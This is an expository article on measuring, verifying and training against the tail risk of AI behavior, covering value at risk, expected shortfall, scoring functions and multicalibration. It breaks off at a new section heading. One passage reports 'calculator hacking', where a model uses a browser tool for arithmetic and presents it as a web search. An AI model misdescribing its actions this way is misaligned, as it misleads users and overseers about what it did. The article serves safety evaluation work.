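# Learning and Verifying the Tail Risk of AI Behavior from Preferences and Scores

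## What tail risk means for an AI system, and what data could show it

Tail risk is the risk from a system's rare, worst outcomes. An outcome is a single response for a chatbot and a whole episode for an AI agent that works through many steps. Most outcomes are harmless, but a few may contain instructions for a weapon, dangerous medical advice or a command that deletes someone's files, and an average over many test cases is little guide to those few. Navaie (2026) observes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most fields of AI research would count a 99.9% success rate as excellent, while a safety claim has to account for the other 0.1%. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that limiting average harm during training does not control the tail, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average.

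Rare failures become a practical problem when a system has many users. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If each of them sent one message a week, a failure with a one-in-ten-million chance per message would still happen about 120 times a week. Safety test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compared with billions a day in deployment.

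### The loss, and what is random in it

The loss L is a number that measures how harmful one response or episode is, with larger numbers being worse. L is random for up to three reasons. Users send different prompts. A language model normally generates text by sampling, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The person or model that assigns the loss, called the judge, may also grade the same response differently on different days.

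A claim about the tail of L is well defined only once it specifies which of these vary and how, and published papers make different choices. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) switched off sampling, so each prompt has exactly one response and only the prompt is random. They define a behavioral tail by the model, the severity measure and the prompt distribution together. They built their own prompt distribution artificially from a second model's internal word representations, and they warn against reading the resulting probabilities as rates in real use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead hold the query fixed and estimate the chance that a sampled response to it is harmful. They found that even innocent rewordings of a query can shift that chance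 by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues combine the two sources of randomness by first finding each query's chance of producing a bad response, then studying the largest of those chances across queries.

Measured tail risk can depend heavily on whether prompts are pooled or treated separately. Suppose a chatbot's responses always have loss 0 on 90% of prompts and loss 10 on the other 10%. The worst tenth of all responses, pooled across prompts, has an average loss of 10. Taking the average loss of the worst tenth of responses to each prompt, then averaging over prompts, gives 1. Liu and colleagues' training objective uses the second calculation, so a reliable failure on a narrow class of prompts counts only in proportion to how common those prompts are.

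The judge's grading scale also limits what the data can show, even when its grades are correct. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge with five possible grades (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and counted anything from 0.75 up as harmful. A bad response and a catastrophic one can both get a 1, and no later statistical analysis of the grades can separate them. Thousands of responses share these five values, so many are tied, which affects how one defines the tail.

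### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Choose a worst fraction α (alpha), say 10% or 1%. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss at which the worst fraction begins. In symbols it is the (1 − α) quantile:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α.

Expected shortfall, or ES, is the average loss over the worst fraction. Machine-learning papers usually call it conditional value at risk (CVaR). The definition that works for every distribution averages VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

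ES_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(L) dβ.

Both measures are familiar from finance. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) uses the same integral for the lower tail of an asset's value, where the bad outcomes are. For losses, the bad outcomes are in the upper tail.

Take α = 10% and a system whose loss is 10 with probability 2.5%, 5 with probability 50%, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.025 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.75. A loss of 0 covers only 47.5% of outcomes, and losses up to 5 cover 97.5%, so the 90% quantile, and with it VaR, is 5. The worst 10% of outcomes then consists of the 2.5% with loss 10 plus another 7.5% with loss 5, which gives

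ES = (2.5 × 10 + 7.5 × 5) / 10 = 6.25.

In this example the integral gives 6.25. Averaging every loss at or above VaR gives only about 5.24, because it includes all the outcomes tied at 5, which make up more than half of the distribution. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 10, which is too high. Liu and colleagues define the measure as the first average (for rewards, where low is bad), but they train with a different formula, the smallest value of η + E[max(L − η, 0)]/α over all thresholds η. Here the best threshold is 5, and the formula gives 6.25, the same as the integral.

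A system whose loss is always 2.75 has the same mean as the one above but no bad tail, so the mean alone can't measure tail risk. VaR doesn't measure how large the worst losses are. If the loss of 10 became 1,000, VaR would stay at 5, while ES would rise to 253.75. The main reason to use ES is that it depends on how bad the worst outcomes are.

### Grades, comparisons and forecasts

Three kinds of data bear on these quantities, and people easily confuse them because all three can end up as "scores".

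Numerical grades of responses are the most direct evidence of tail risk. They are cardinal feedback, meaning they show how much better one response is than another, as far as the judge's scale allows. An evaluator can estimate tail risk by sorting the grades and averaging the worst fraction, α. However, with 1,000 graded responses and α = 1%, that average uses only ten responses.

Comparisons are ordinal feedback, so they record only which of two responses is better, not by how much. A preference for a courteous refusal over a curt one is recorded the same way as a preference for a refusal over working bomb instructions.

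With forecasts, what gets the grade is the prediction. Someone states a number or a whole distribution in advance, the outcome occurs, and a rule turns the pair into a penalty. OpenAI has done this with its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT deployment, generated the next response with a newer model, and counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior appeared. They used those rates as forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, froze them before looking at the outcomes, and then had an AI grader label real traffic. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N responses, the penalty is

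−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)),

whose expected value is lowest when p is the true rate. By this measure the simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. Its worst miss was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search: the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the observed rate was 35.2.

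These forecasts estimate how often something happens, not how bad it is, so even perfect forecasts would leave ES undetermined. They also don't cover the far tail. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) excludes behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages from what the method can be expected to measure.

The data needed depends on the task. Estimating a tail property means computing a number from a sample, as Eshra and colleagues do for the probability that a response exceeds a given length. Training against the tail means changing the model so that its worst outcomes improve. This requires a usable signal for each response, and the tail shifts as the model changes. Verifying a claim means checking whether later outcomes fit a figure that somebody else has reported, which in finance is called a backtest. A method that works for one of these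 tasks can be useless for another. Fissler and colleagues distinguish testing whether a reported figure is correct from comparing two reporters to see which is doing better, and the theory of scoring functions matters mainly for the comparison.

### Scoring functions and elicitability

A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty for having reported x when the outcome is y, so lower is better. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) defines the terms that the rest of the theory uses. A scoring function is strictly consistent for a property of a distribution, such as its mean, if, for every distribution in the class under study, the expected score is lowest only at the true value of that property. A property is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function. With such a function, a forecaster who wants a good average score has a reason to report exactly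 the property asked for, and average scores are a fair way to rank forecasters.

The mean is elicitable through squared error, (x − y)², provided the variance is finite. A quantile is elicitable through the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, a report that turns out too low costs 0.9 per unit of the gap, and a report that turns out too high costs 0.1 per unit. Because undershooting is nine times as expensive, the best report is the level that outcomes exceed about one time in ten. Applied to the example distribution, the two functions give these expected scores:

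| Report | Expected squared error | Expected pinball loss (90% quantile) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 (the mean) | 7.44 | 1.31 |
| 5 (VaR) | 12.50 | 0.35 |
| 6.25 (ES) | 19.69 | 0.44 |

A forecaster who knows the distribution perfectly and reports its ES is outscored under both scoring functions. Gneiting showed that ES alone has no strictly consistent scoring function. Suitable functions do exist for VaR and ES reported together.

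A mismatch between the question and the scoring function can rank uninformed forecasters above an informed one, even when the question is as simple as the mean. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day. A "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The pessimist beat the informed forecaster on average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because absolute error is the scoring function for the median and the median was far below the mean. Under relative error, the optimist came first.

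A scoring rule for forecasts of the whole distribution is proper if the true distribution has the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution ties with it. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may not distinguish forecasts with different tails. Gneiting proves that any consistent scoring function becomes a proper scoring rule when it is used to score the relevant property of the forecast distribution. For squared error that property is the mean, so two forecasts with the same mean get the same score, however different their tails. For a yes-or-no event, the rate determines the whole distribution, so scoring the rate also scores the distribution. The penalty that Williams and colleagues used is a proper scoring rule for such events.

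### Training on preferences

Much of the data that shapes a chatbot consists of comparisons, which are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu and colleagues describe the usual three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. Next, the model generates several responses to each prompt, annotators mark which they prefer, and the developers use these preferences to fit a reward model, a second model that assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to prompt x. Finally, they adjust the language model to maximize its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Because the expected reward is an average over all responses, the standard method gives no special weight to the tail. A risk-averse version instead uses the average over the worst fraction of responses. Both versions treat the reward as a grade, although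 the reward model was fitted to comparisons.

The step from comparisons to numbers needs an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward and that the chance of an annotator preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is a logistic function of the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

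When two rewards are equal, an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either side. The chance of choosing the side with the higher reward rises to about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 95% with a gap of 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the gap. Under this model, the data reflect the size of a gap only through how consistently annotators choose one side.

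People disagree about how much it matters that ES can be scored only alongside VaR. Fissler and colleagues describe a lively debate in finance over whether anyone can check ES forecasts at all. One view is that lacking its own scoring function is a defect in a number meant to hold developers to account, and that developers should report quantiles or failure rates instead. Others answer that asking for both ES and VaR solves the problem. A third view is that the data are the main obstacle, because comparisons may not show how severe a failure is, and a finite test set may contain nothing from the part of the tail that matters, whatever the scoring rule.

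## Why expected shortfall cannot be scored on its own

Critics of ES can cite a proof that no scoring function makes the true ES the best report for every distribution. The reason is how ES behaves when an evaluator pools two groups of outcomes.

### The convex-level-set condition

Kent Osband stated the underlying condition, which concerns mixtures of distributions, in an unpublished 1985 doctoral thesis on incentives for better cost forecasts. Gneiting gives a version with a short proof. A draw from a mixture of two distributions F₀ and F₁ comes from F₁ with probability p and from F₀ otherwise, so the mixture is F_p = (1 − p)F₀ + pF₁. Pooled test results are mixtures. For example, if half of a chatbot's traffic is coding questions and half is medical questions, the loss over all traffic follows the equal mixture of the two groups' loss distributions.

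If an elicitable property T has the same value t for two distributions F₀ and F₁, it must also equal t for every mixture of them that belongs to the class of distributions under study. This is Osband's condition, also called the convex level sets condition because the distributions for which T equals t form a level set, and a set that contains all mixtures of its members is convex.

The proof takes a few lines. Because T is elicitable, it has a strictly consistent scoring function S. Write S̄(x, F) for the expected score of the report x when outcomes follow F. Since a draw from the mixture is a draw from F₀ with probability 1 − p and from F₁ with probability p,

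S̄(x, F_p) = (1 − p) S̄(x, F₀) + p S̄(x, F₁).

The report t has a strictly lower expected score than any other report x under both F₀ and F₁, and therefore also under their mixture F_p. Because the score is strictly consistent, only the true value T(F_p) has the lowest expected score under F_p, so T(F_p) = t.

The mean passes this test, since two groups with an average loss of 3 still have an average loss of 3 when pooled. Quantiles also pass. The variance fails, and *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) repeats a simple example in which one group's outcome is always 0 and another's is always 1. Each group has variance 0, but pooling them equally gives a variance of 0.25. A property can pass the test without being elicitable. The mode, for example, has convex level sets but no strictly consistent scoring function (Brehmer, 2017, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk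 Management*). ES fails the test, which is enough to show that it is not elicitable.

### Two groups with the same expected shortfall

Let α be 10%, and let a chatbot receive two kinds of prompt in equal numbers. On "steady" prompts its loss is always 5. On "erratic" prompts its loss is 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise.

| Prompts | Mean loss | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 |
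| Erratic | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal pool | 2.75 | 5 | 6.25 |

Among the worst tenth of outcomes for the erratic prompts, half the losses are 10 and half are 0, so the average is 5, the same as for the steady prompts. The pooled distribution, with a loss of 10 in 2.5% of cases and 5 in 50%, is the example used earlier to define ES.

A strictly consistent scoring function for ES would have its lowest expected score at 5 for the steady prompts, at 5 for the erratic prompts and at 6.25 for the pool. But by the proof above, if the lowest expected score is at 5 for both groups of prompts, it is also at 5 for the pool, so no scoring function can meet all three requirements.

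The problem remains even without the ties in this example. Gneiting constructs a similar pair of distributions and notes that replacing the single points with narrow continuous humps gives the same result. A coarse grading scale doesn't help either, because the example uses only three values of the loss and so also applies to a judge whose grades are 0, 0.5 and 1.

Fissler and colleagues credit the result for ES to both Gneiting and Stefan Weber. In *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency* (2006), Weber asked which risk measures have convex acceptance and rejection sets, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable distributions is acceptable and a mixture of two unacceptable ones is unacceptable. These measures are close relatives of utility-based shortfall risk, which is the smallest amount one must subtract from the loss to bring its expected disutility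 under a set limit. Despite its name, this is not ES. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (2014) later relaxed some of Weber's assumptions for measures that never penalize diversification.

Weber studied whether risk judgments stay consistent as information arrives, and the chatbot shows how they can fail to. Suppose a reviewer approves any system whose ES is at most 5. The chatbot passes if the reviewer knows that the next prompt is steady, and it also passes if the reviewer knows that the prompt is erratic. But a reviewer who doesn't yet know which kind is coming must reject it.

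Another average of the tail would not avoid the problem. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) extends Gneiting's result to all spectral risk measures except the plain mean. These are weighted averages of quantiles in which worse outcomes never get less weight, and ES is one of them. The same paper shows what remains for someone who wants a single elicitable number that also satisfies the usual "coherence" axioms of finance, one of which is that the risk of two losses added together never exceeds the sum of their risks. The only candidates are certain expectiles. The 90% expectile is the x that solves

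0.9 E[max(L − x, 0)] = 0.1 E[max(x − L, 0)].

The expectile is 5 for the steady prompts, 3.21 for the erratic prompts and 4.76 for the pool, so the pooled value lies between those of the two groups. The expectile responds to the size of the worst losses, but it also depends on outcomes outside the tail and is much harder to explain to a regulator than "the average of the worst tenth".

### Why a pooled tail can be worse than every group's

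The example also matters outside forecast scoring. A developer who tests coding and medical prompts separately and finds an ES of 5 on each cannot conclude that the whole product has an ES of 5.

This happens because the worst tenth of the pool need not contain a tenth of each group. Here it contains 5% of the erratic responses, all of them tens, and 15% of the steady ones. Fives from the steady group replace the zeros that lowered the average of the erratic group's own tail.

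The ES of a pool is never lower than the weighted average of its groups' ES. Taking the worst tenth of each group gives one possible tenth of the pool, and its average loss is that weighted average. The pool's own worst tenth has an average loss at least as high as that of any other tenth. The training objective of Liu and colleagues averages the ES of each prompt, so it never exceeds the pooled ES.

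If losses are never negative, pooled ES is also always less than twice the highest group ES. The pool's worst tenth contains two kinds of outcomes. Those that were already in their own group's worst tenth contribute at most the highest group ES. Each of the others is no larger than its group's VaR, which is no larger than that group's ES, so together they contribute at most the same amount again. Pooled ES can come close to this limit. For example, if steady prompts are 10% of traffic and the other 90% have a loss of 500 once in a thousand responses and 0 otherwise, both groups have an ES of 5 and the pool has an ES of about 9.5.

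None of this conflicts with the fact that ES rewards diversification, a property finance writers often praise. Diversification adds two losses together, as when a bank holds two assets at once, while pooling takes each outcome from one group or the other. The coherence axioms don't limit how a risk measure behaves under pooling.

### What the result rules out

In general, no scoring function can train a neural network to predict ES from a prompt when ES is the network's only output and training minimizes the average score over graded examples. Suppose one did work when the network could tell steady prompts from erratic ones, so that it learned to output 5 for both. If the network lost access to the feature that separates them, the correct output would become 6.25, but the same training would still lead to 5.

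Forecasters who report only ES cannot be ranked reliably, for the same reason. If one forecaster correctly reports 6.25 for the pool and a rival reports 5, any scoring function that scores the two groups correctly will give the rival the better average score in the long run, and more data will make this wrong ranking more certain. This is the strongest form of the critics' complaint, because a failure rate reported alone does not have this problem.

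Multicalibration of ES alone is impossible too. A predictor is calibrated for a property if the property, computed over all prompts that get the prediction v, equals v. Multicalibration also requires this within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as medical prompts, prompts in Spanish and prompts from new users. Noarov and Roth proved that, under mild conditions, a continuous property can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable, and ES alone is not. In *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025) have since found more efficient algorithms for properties that are elicitable.

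In the chatbot example, ES predictions cannot be exactly calibrated on the steady prompts, on the erratic prompts and on all prompts at the same time. Calibration within each group requires a prediction of 5 for every prompt. All prompts then share the same prediction, but their pooled ES is 6.25, so even a predictor that gives the exact ES of every prompt fails the check. Predicting 5 for steady prompts and 5.001 for erratic ones would avoid this pooling, but an evaluator who rounds predictions into bins, as is usual with finite data, would put the two groups back together.

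Distortion risk measures reweight outcomes by their rank before averaging them. Noarov and Roth conclude more generally that none of these measures can be multicalibrated alone, except the mean, quantiles and two close variants of quantiles. They also find that ES can be multicalibrated jointly with the matching quantile.

### What it leaves open

The theorem concerns which report gets the best expected score. ES can still be computed from data by sorting graded responses and averaging the worst tenth, because this uses no scoring function.

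The proof also assumes that each report is scored against a single outcome. This is realistic in finance, where each trading day happens once and conditions change by the next. An AI evaluator can often run the same system on thousands of prompts from the same distribution, estimate its ES directly and see which forecast was closer. Each forecast then needs its own large sample, and a smaller α requires more runs. Checking whether a single reported figure is correct is a different task from comparing forecasts, and people in banking have argued at length about how to do it.

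The result also doesn't stop developers from choosing or training a model to have low ES. They can do so by adjusting the model and the threshold η together to lower η + E[max(L − η, 0)]/α, whose minimum over η is ES. Noarov and Roth use the same formula, which shows how ES can be easy to minimize but impossible to elicit. The formula reaches its minimum when η is VaR, so a forecaster scored by it has a reason to report VaR, and ES is the resulting score.

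### Restricting the distributions

"Not elicitable" means not elicitable relative to some class of distributions. A scoring function that works for a large class also works for any smaller class inside it, but a statistic that is not elicitable for the large class may be elicitable for the smaller one. Brehmer gives the variance as an example. Among distributions with mean 0, the variance is the average of the squared outcome, so it is elicitable.

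One way to do this for ES is to assume the shape of the tail. If losses follow an exponential distribution, ES at 10% is always 1 + ln 10, or about 3.30, times the mean. The squared error between the loss and the report divided by 3.30 then elicits ES. This method grades forecasters on the average loss and relies on the assumed shape to get from there to the worst outcomes. For the chatbot, the best report is 16.5 for the steady prompts and 1.65 for the erratic ones, although the true ES is 5 for both. The theorem does not apply to the exponential family because a mixture of two different exponential distributions is not exponential. But a deployed chatbot's traffic is a mixture of many kinds of prompt, so the exponential assumption is hard to defend there.

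Yes-or-no harm labels also avoid the problem. If the loss L is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and the harm rate is p, then ES at 10% is 10p, up to a maximum of 1. The scoring function (0.1x − L)², with reports x between 0 and 1, is strictly consistent for it, and mixing two distributions with the same ES leaves ES unchanged. But these labels treat all failures as equally bad, so ES contains no information beyond the failure rate, and it stops rising once a tenth of responses are harmful. If a third grade is added, ES again cannot be scored on its own.

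ES can also be scored if VaR is already known. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) calls a property conditionally elicitable if it becomes elicitable once a second, elicitable property is fixed. When every distribution in the class has the same VaR, v, ES is the average of v + max(L − v, 0)/α, so squared error against that quantity elicits it. The steady and erratic prompts can't both belong to such a class, since their VaRs are 5 and 0. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, some other tail properties cannot be elicited even as part of a finite combination of properties.

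This works only if someone knows v in advance. An error in v can only raise the best report, because ES is the minimum of the formula over thresholds. Using 5 for the erratic prompts makes the best report 7.5, and using 0 for the steady prompts makes it 50, ten times the true ES. Forecasters can avoid this problem by reporting VaR along with ES, since *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) proves that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions.

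## Scoring expected shortfall together with value at risk

An evaluator can score ES reports properly if each forecaster also states VaR. This follows from the same formula that developers use to reduce tail risk during training.

### Expected shortfall as a minimum

For a threshold v and an outcome y, let

C(v, y) = v + max(y − v, 0)/α.

The mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced this formula to find investment portfolios with a low ES. Write c(v) for its expected value when y is the random loss L:

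c(v) = v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/α.

Raising v slightly adds to the first term and reduces the second at a rate of P(L > v)/α. So c(v) falls as long as more than a share α of outcomes lies above v, and rises once less than that share does. The lowest point is at v = VaR, and the value there is ES. For the chatbot whose loss is 10 in 2.5% of cases, 5 in 50% and 0 otherwise, with α = 10%:

| Threshold v | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
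|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(v) | 27.5 | 10.5 | 6.25 | 7 | 10 |

C(v, y) equals y plus 1/α times the pinball loss, so ES equals the mean plus 1/α times the lowest expected pinball loss. Here that is 2.75 + 0.35/0.1 = 6.25.

ES is thus the lowest value of an expected score, not the report that achieves it. Likewise, the variance is the lowest value of expected squared error, and the mean is the report that achieves it.

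This also explains why the pooled steady and erratic prompts have a higher ES. Each group reaches its minimum of 5 at a different threshold, but the pool has only one threshold.

### A score for the pair

Once v is fixed, c(v) is an ordinary mean, and means are elicitable. But grading the ES report e by its squared distance from C(v, y) fails when the forecaster also reports v. It gives the forecaster a reason to choose the threshold that makes C(v, y) most predictable, rather than the one that makes it lowest on average. For example, a forecaster who reports 10 for both VaR and ES makes C(v, y) equal to 10 on every outcome and gets a perfect score of 0. The true report (5, 6.25) has an expected score of about 61, because C(5, y) is 5 most of the time and 55 in the worst 2.5% of cases.

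A working score has to favor a low c(v) and an accurate e together. Take any function H that is increasing and strictly concave, meaning that it always rises but at an ever slower rate, and let H′(e) be its slope at e. Then grade the pair with

S(v, e, y) = H(e) + H′(e)(C(v, y) − e).

This is the tangent line to H at e, evaluated at C(v, y). The proof that it works has three steps.

1. The score is a straight-line function of C(v, y), so its expected value is H(e) + H′(e)(c(v) − e).
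2. A strictly concave curve lies below each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact. The expected score is therefore at least H(c(v)), and it equals H(c(v)) only if e = c(v).
3. Since c(v) is never below ES and H is increasing, H(c(v)) is at least H(ES), with equality only if v minimizes c.

The lowest possible expected score is H(ES). When VaR is the only minimizer of c, a forecaster achieves this score only by reporting the true VaR and ES.

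With H = ln, the natural logarithm, the score is ln e + C(v, y)/e − 1. For the example chatbot it gives:

| Report (VaR, ES) | Score if the loss is 0 or 5 | Score if the loss is 10 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6.25), the truth | 1.633 | 9.633 | 1.833 |
| (5, 5) | 1.609 | 11.609 | 1.859 |
| (5, 8) | 1.704 | 7.954 | 1.861 |

The report of 5 scores slightly better than the truth on 97.5% of responses and much worse on the other 2.5%. The evaluator can detect its disadvantage only after seeing enough of the worst responses.

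### The full family of scores

*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* describes a wider family, now known as Fissler–Ziegel scores after its authors. Converted to losses, they have the form

S(v, e, y) = (1{y ≤ v} − (1 − α))(g(v) − g(y)) + H(e) + H′(e)(C(v, y) − e),

where 1{y ≤ v} is 1 if y is at most v and 0 otherwise. The first term scores VaR alone, and with g(v) = v it is the pinball loss. An evaluator may also add any term that depends only on the outcome, since this shifts all forecasters' scores equally. The score is strictly consistent if g never decreases, H is strictly increasing and strictly concave, the losses have a finite mean, the expected scores exist, and VaR is the only point that splits off the worst fraction. Forecasters may report any pair in which ES is at least VaR. The paper also proves a converse. Under further smoothness conditions, and for a rich enough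 class of distributions with continuous densities, every strictly consistent score for the pair has this form almost everywhere.

In all of these scores, H′(e) multiplies C(v, y), so the score doesn't separate into one part for VaR and another for ES. If it did, the second part would elicit ES alone, which is impossible. The joint elicitability of VaR and ES also refuted a conjecture by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash that a non-elicitable property can be elicited together with others only when the whole set of reports is a relabeling of elicitable properties. The mean and variance are a relabeling of the average outcome and the average squared outcome, but VaR and ES are not a relabeling of elicitable properties.

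The theorem also applies to several tail levels at once. For example, a weighted average of the ES at 10% and the ES at 1% is elicitable together with the VaRs at those two levels. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Tail Risk Measures* extends the pairing with VaR to other summaries of the tail, provided the same summary is elicitable when applied to a whole distribution.

An earlier score by Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely required ES to stay below a fixed multiple of VaR. This may be reasonable for a bank's portfolio, but the erratic prompts have a VaR of 0 and an ES of 5, so no multiple is large enough. A model that is harmless in most of its responses will often have a VaR of 0 and a positive ES.

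Part of the original theorem was wrong. It allowed g to decrease as long as the rest of the score made up for it, and it allowed evaluators to restrict which pairs forecasters could report. *Erratum* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) gives a counterexample with α = 5% and a loss that is always 0. The true report (0, 0) scores −2, while a report of −2 for VaR and 1.8 for ES scores −11.61, which is much better. The erratum repairs the theorem by adding a condition on the set of permitted reports. This condition already holds when forecasters may report any pair with ES at least as large as VaR. The tangent-line proof above doesn't use the faulty step.

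### Judges with a few grades

Tied scores from a coarse judge are not a problem by themselves. Half of the example chatbot's responses are tied at 5, and its VaR is still clearly 5.

The score can't identify the VaR when the boundary of the worst fraction falls exactly between two grades. Suppose that 90% of responses get a 0 and 10% get a 1. With α = 10%, c(v) equals 1 for every v from 0 to 1, so forecasters who report a VaR of 0, 0.4 or 1 all get the same expected score, even though the VaR is by definition the smallest of these values, 0. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* suggests that no score can elicit the pair for classes that include such distributions. The ES report is unaffected because, by step 2 of the proof, e = 1 is still the only best choice.

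The share of responses that get a 1 is more often close to 10% than exactly 10%. If the share is 10.1%, VaR is 1 and ES is 1. If it is 9.9%, VaR is 0 and ES is 0.99. This small change in behavior moves VaR from one end of the scale to the other but barely changes ES. An evaluator with a coarse judge should therefore give little weight to a forecaster's VaR error, even though the VaR report is needed to compute the score.

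The choice of H also matters for very safe systems. The logarithm is defined only for ES above 0, and its slope grows without limit as e approaches 0. On a test set with no harmful responses, a forecaster who reports (0, 0.0001) gets a far better score than one who reports (0, 0.01), although the data barely distinguish them. Fissler and colleagues used a function with a bounded slope in their simulation, which in terms of losses is H(e) = −ln(1 + exp(−e)).

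### Learning to predict the pair

A developer can use the same scores to train a neural network that predicts v and e for each prompt, adjusting it to lower the average joint score over graded responses. Computing e as v plus a non-negative gap keeps the pair in the permitted range. If the network can distinguish steady prompts from erratic ones, it learns (5, 5) for the steady ones and (0, 5) for the erratic ones. If it can't, it learns (5, 6.25) for both, which is correct for the two kinds pooled together. *Regression-Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2022) uses such a joint regression because a regression for ES alone is infeasible.

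*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (Taylor and Wang, 2025) compares ways of combining up to 90 methods for forecasting the daily returns of six stock indices, with α = 2.5%. It uses the H = ln score, up to a constant, to fit several of the methods and to choose the weights in the combinations. Some of the fitted models make ES a constant multiple of VaR, and others model the gap between them separately. Combining only six methods, chosen for diversity and weighted by past performance, gave the best results overall. Each fit used 1,800 days of data, of which about 45 would lie in the worst 2.5%.

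The joint multicalibration of Noarov and Roth also relies on reporting the pair. The predictor's cells are now pairs of values, so prompts with predictions (5, 5) and (0, 5) no longer share a cell. Among prompts with the same true VaR v, ES is the mean of C(v, L), so the ES of the pooled prompts is the average of their individual ES values.

Their algorithm alternates between correcting the VaR and ES predictions. Among prompts with the same ES prediction, it first looks for a group where the share of losses below the predicted VaR is wrong, and adjusts the VaR prediction for that group. Then, for each value of the VaR prediction, it corrects the ES predictions of the prompts with that value. Each kind of correction can undo some of the other, and most of the proof shows that the process still ends. To show this, they assume that the share of losses below v changes smoothly and steadily as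 v changes. A judge with five grades violates this assumption, because the share jumps at each grade.

Learning the second number as well takes more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that multicalibrating VaR and ES to within an error ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples, compared with 1/ε³ for the mean alone, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as much data for the pair and 8 times as much for the mean. These rates hold when losses lie between 0 and 1, their density stays between two fixed positive bounds, and the number of groups grows at most polynomially in 1/ε. The lower bound is for the hardest such distributions, so easier ones may need fewer examples. The constants depend on α. For example, the proof uses the maximum change in C(v, y) per unit of v, which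 is 9 at α = 10% and 99 at α = 1%.

### Training against the tail, and what it does to calibration

The impossibility theorem doesn't prevent a developer from training a model to have a low ES, because the developer can lower c(v) directly without anyone reporting ES. Each training step adjusts the threshold v and then the model's parameters. The threshold moves up if more than a share α of the current responses have losses above it, and down if fewer do. The parameters then move in the direction that lowers the losses above v, each with weight 1/α, while responses with losses below v have no influence. As the model improves and its tail losses fall, v falls too.

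Problems can arise when the loss in the formula is a model's prediction error instead of the harm done by a response, because replacing the average of a proper scoring rule with its ES makes the rule improper. Suppose a model has to state the probability of an event that happens in 1% of cases, and it can't tell the cases apart. Training on the average squared error leads it to predict 1%, which is correct. Training on the average of the worst tenth of squared errors leads it to predict 10%, because the worst tenth includes every case where the event happened but only some of the others, so the event happened in a tenth of the cases that count in training. For an event with a true rate of 20%, the same training leads to a prediction of 50%.

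Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, studied CVaR training in general. They split prediction error into calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and refinement error, the error that remains because the predictions don't fully determine the outcome. They concluded that CVaR training reduces both errors for cases in the tail at the expense of the other cases.

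Their simulation of a rare disease shows why someone might accept this trade-off. Among patients with the disease, the calibration error was 21.1% with ordinary training and 7.5% with CVaR training. Over all patients, it fell from 6.4% to 3.7%. CVaR training won't always improve the average calibration and refinement errors, though the paper suggests it would. The two errors add up to the average loss, which ordinary training already minimizes, and in the 1% example CVaR training miscalibrates a prediction that was perfectly calibrated.

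Verma and colleagues advise against CVaR as the standard objective for a general-purpose language model, but see a use for it in fine-tuning for particular safety-critical applications. To forecast ES well, a developer should train the forecaster on the average joint score and reserve the tail-averse objective for the system whose harm is being forecast.

### Comparing two forecasters

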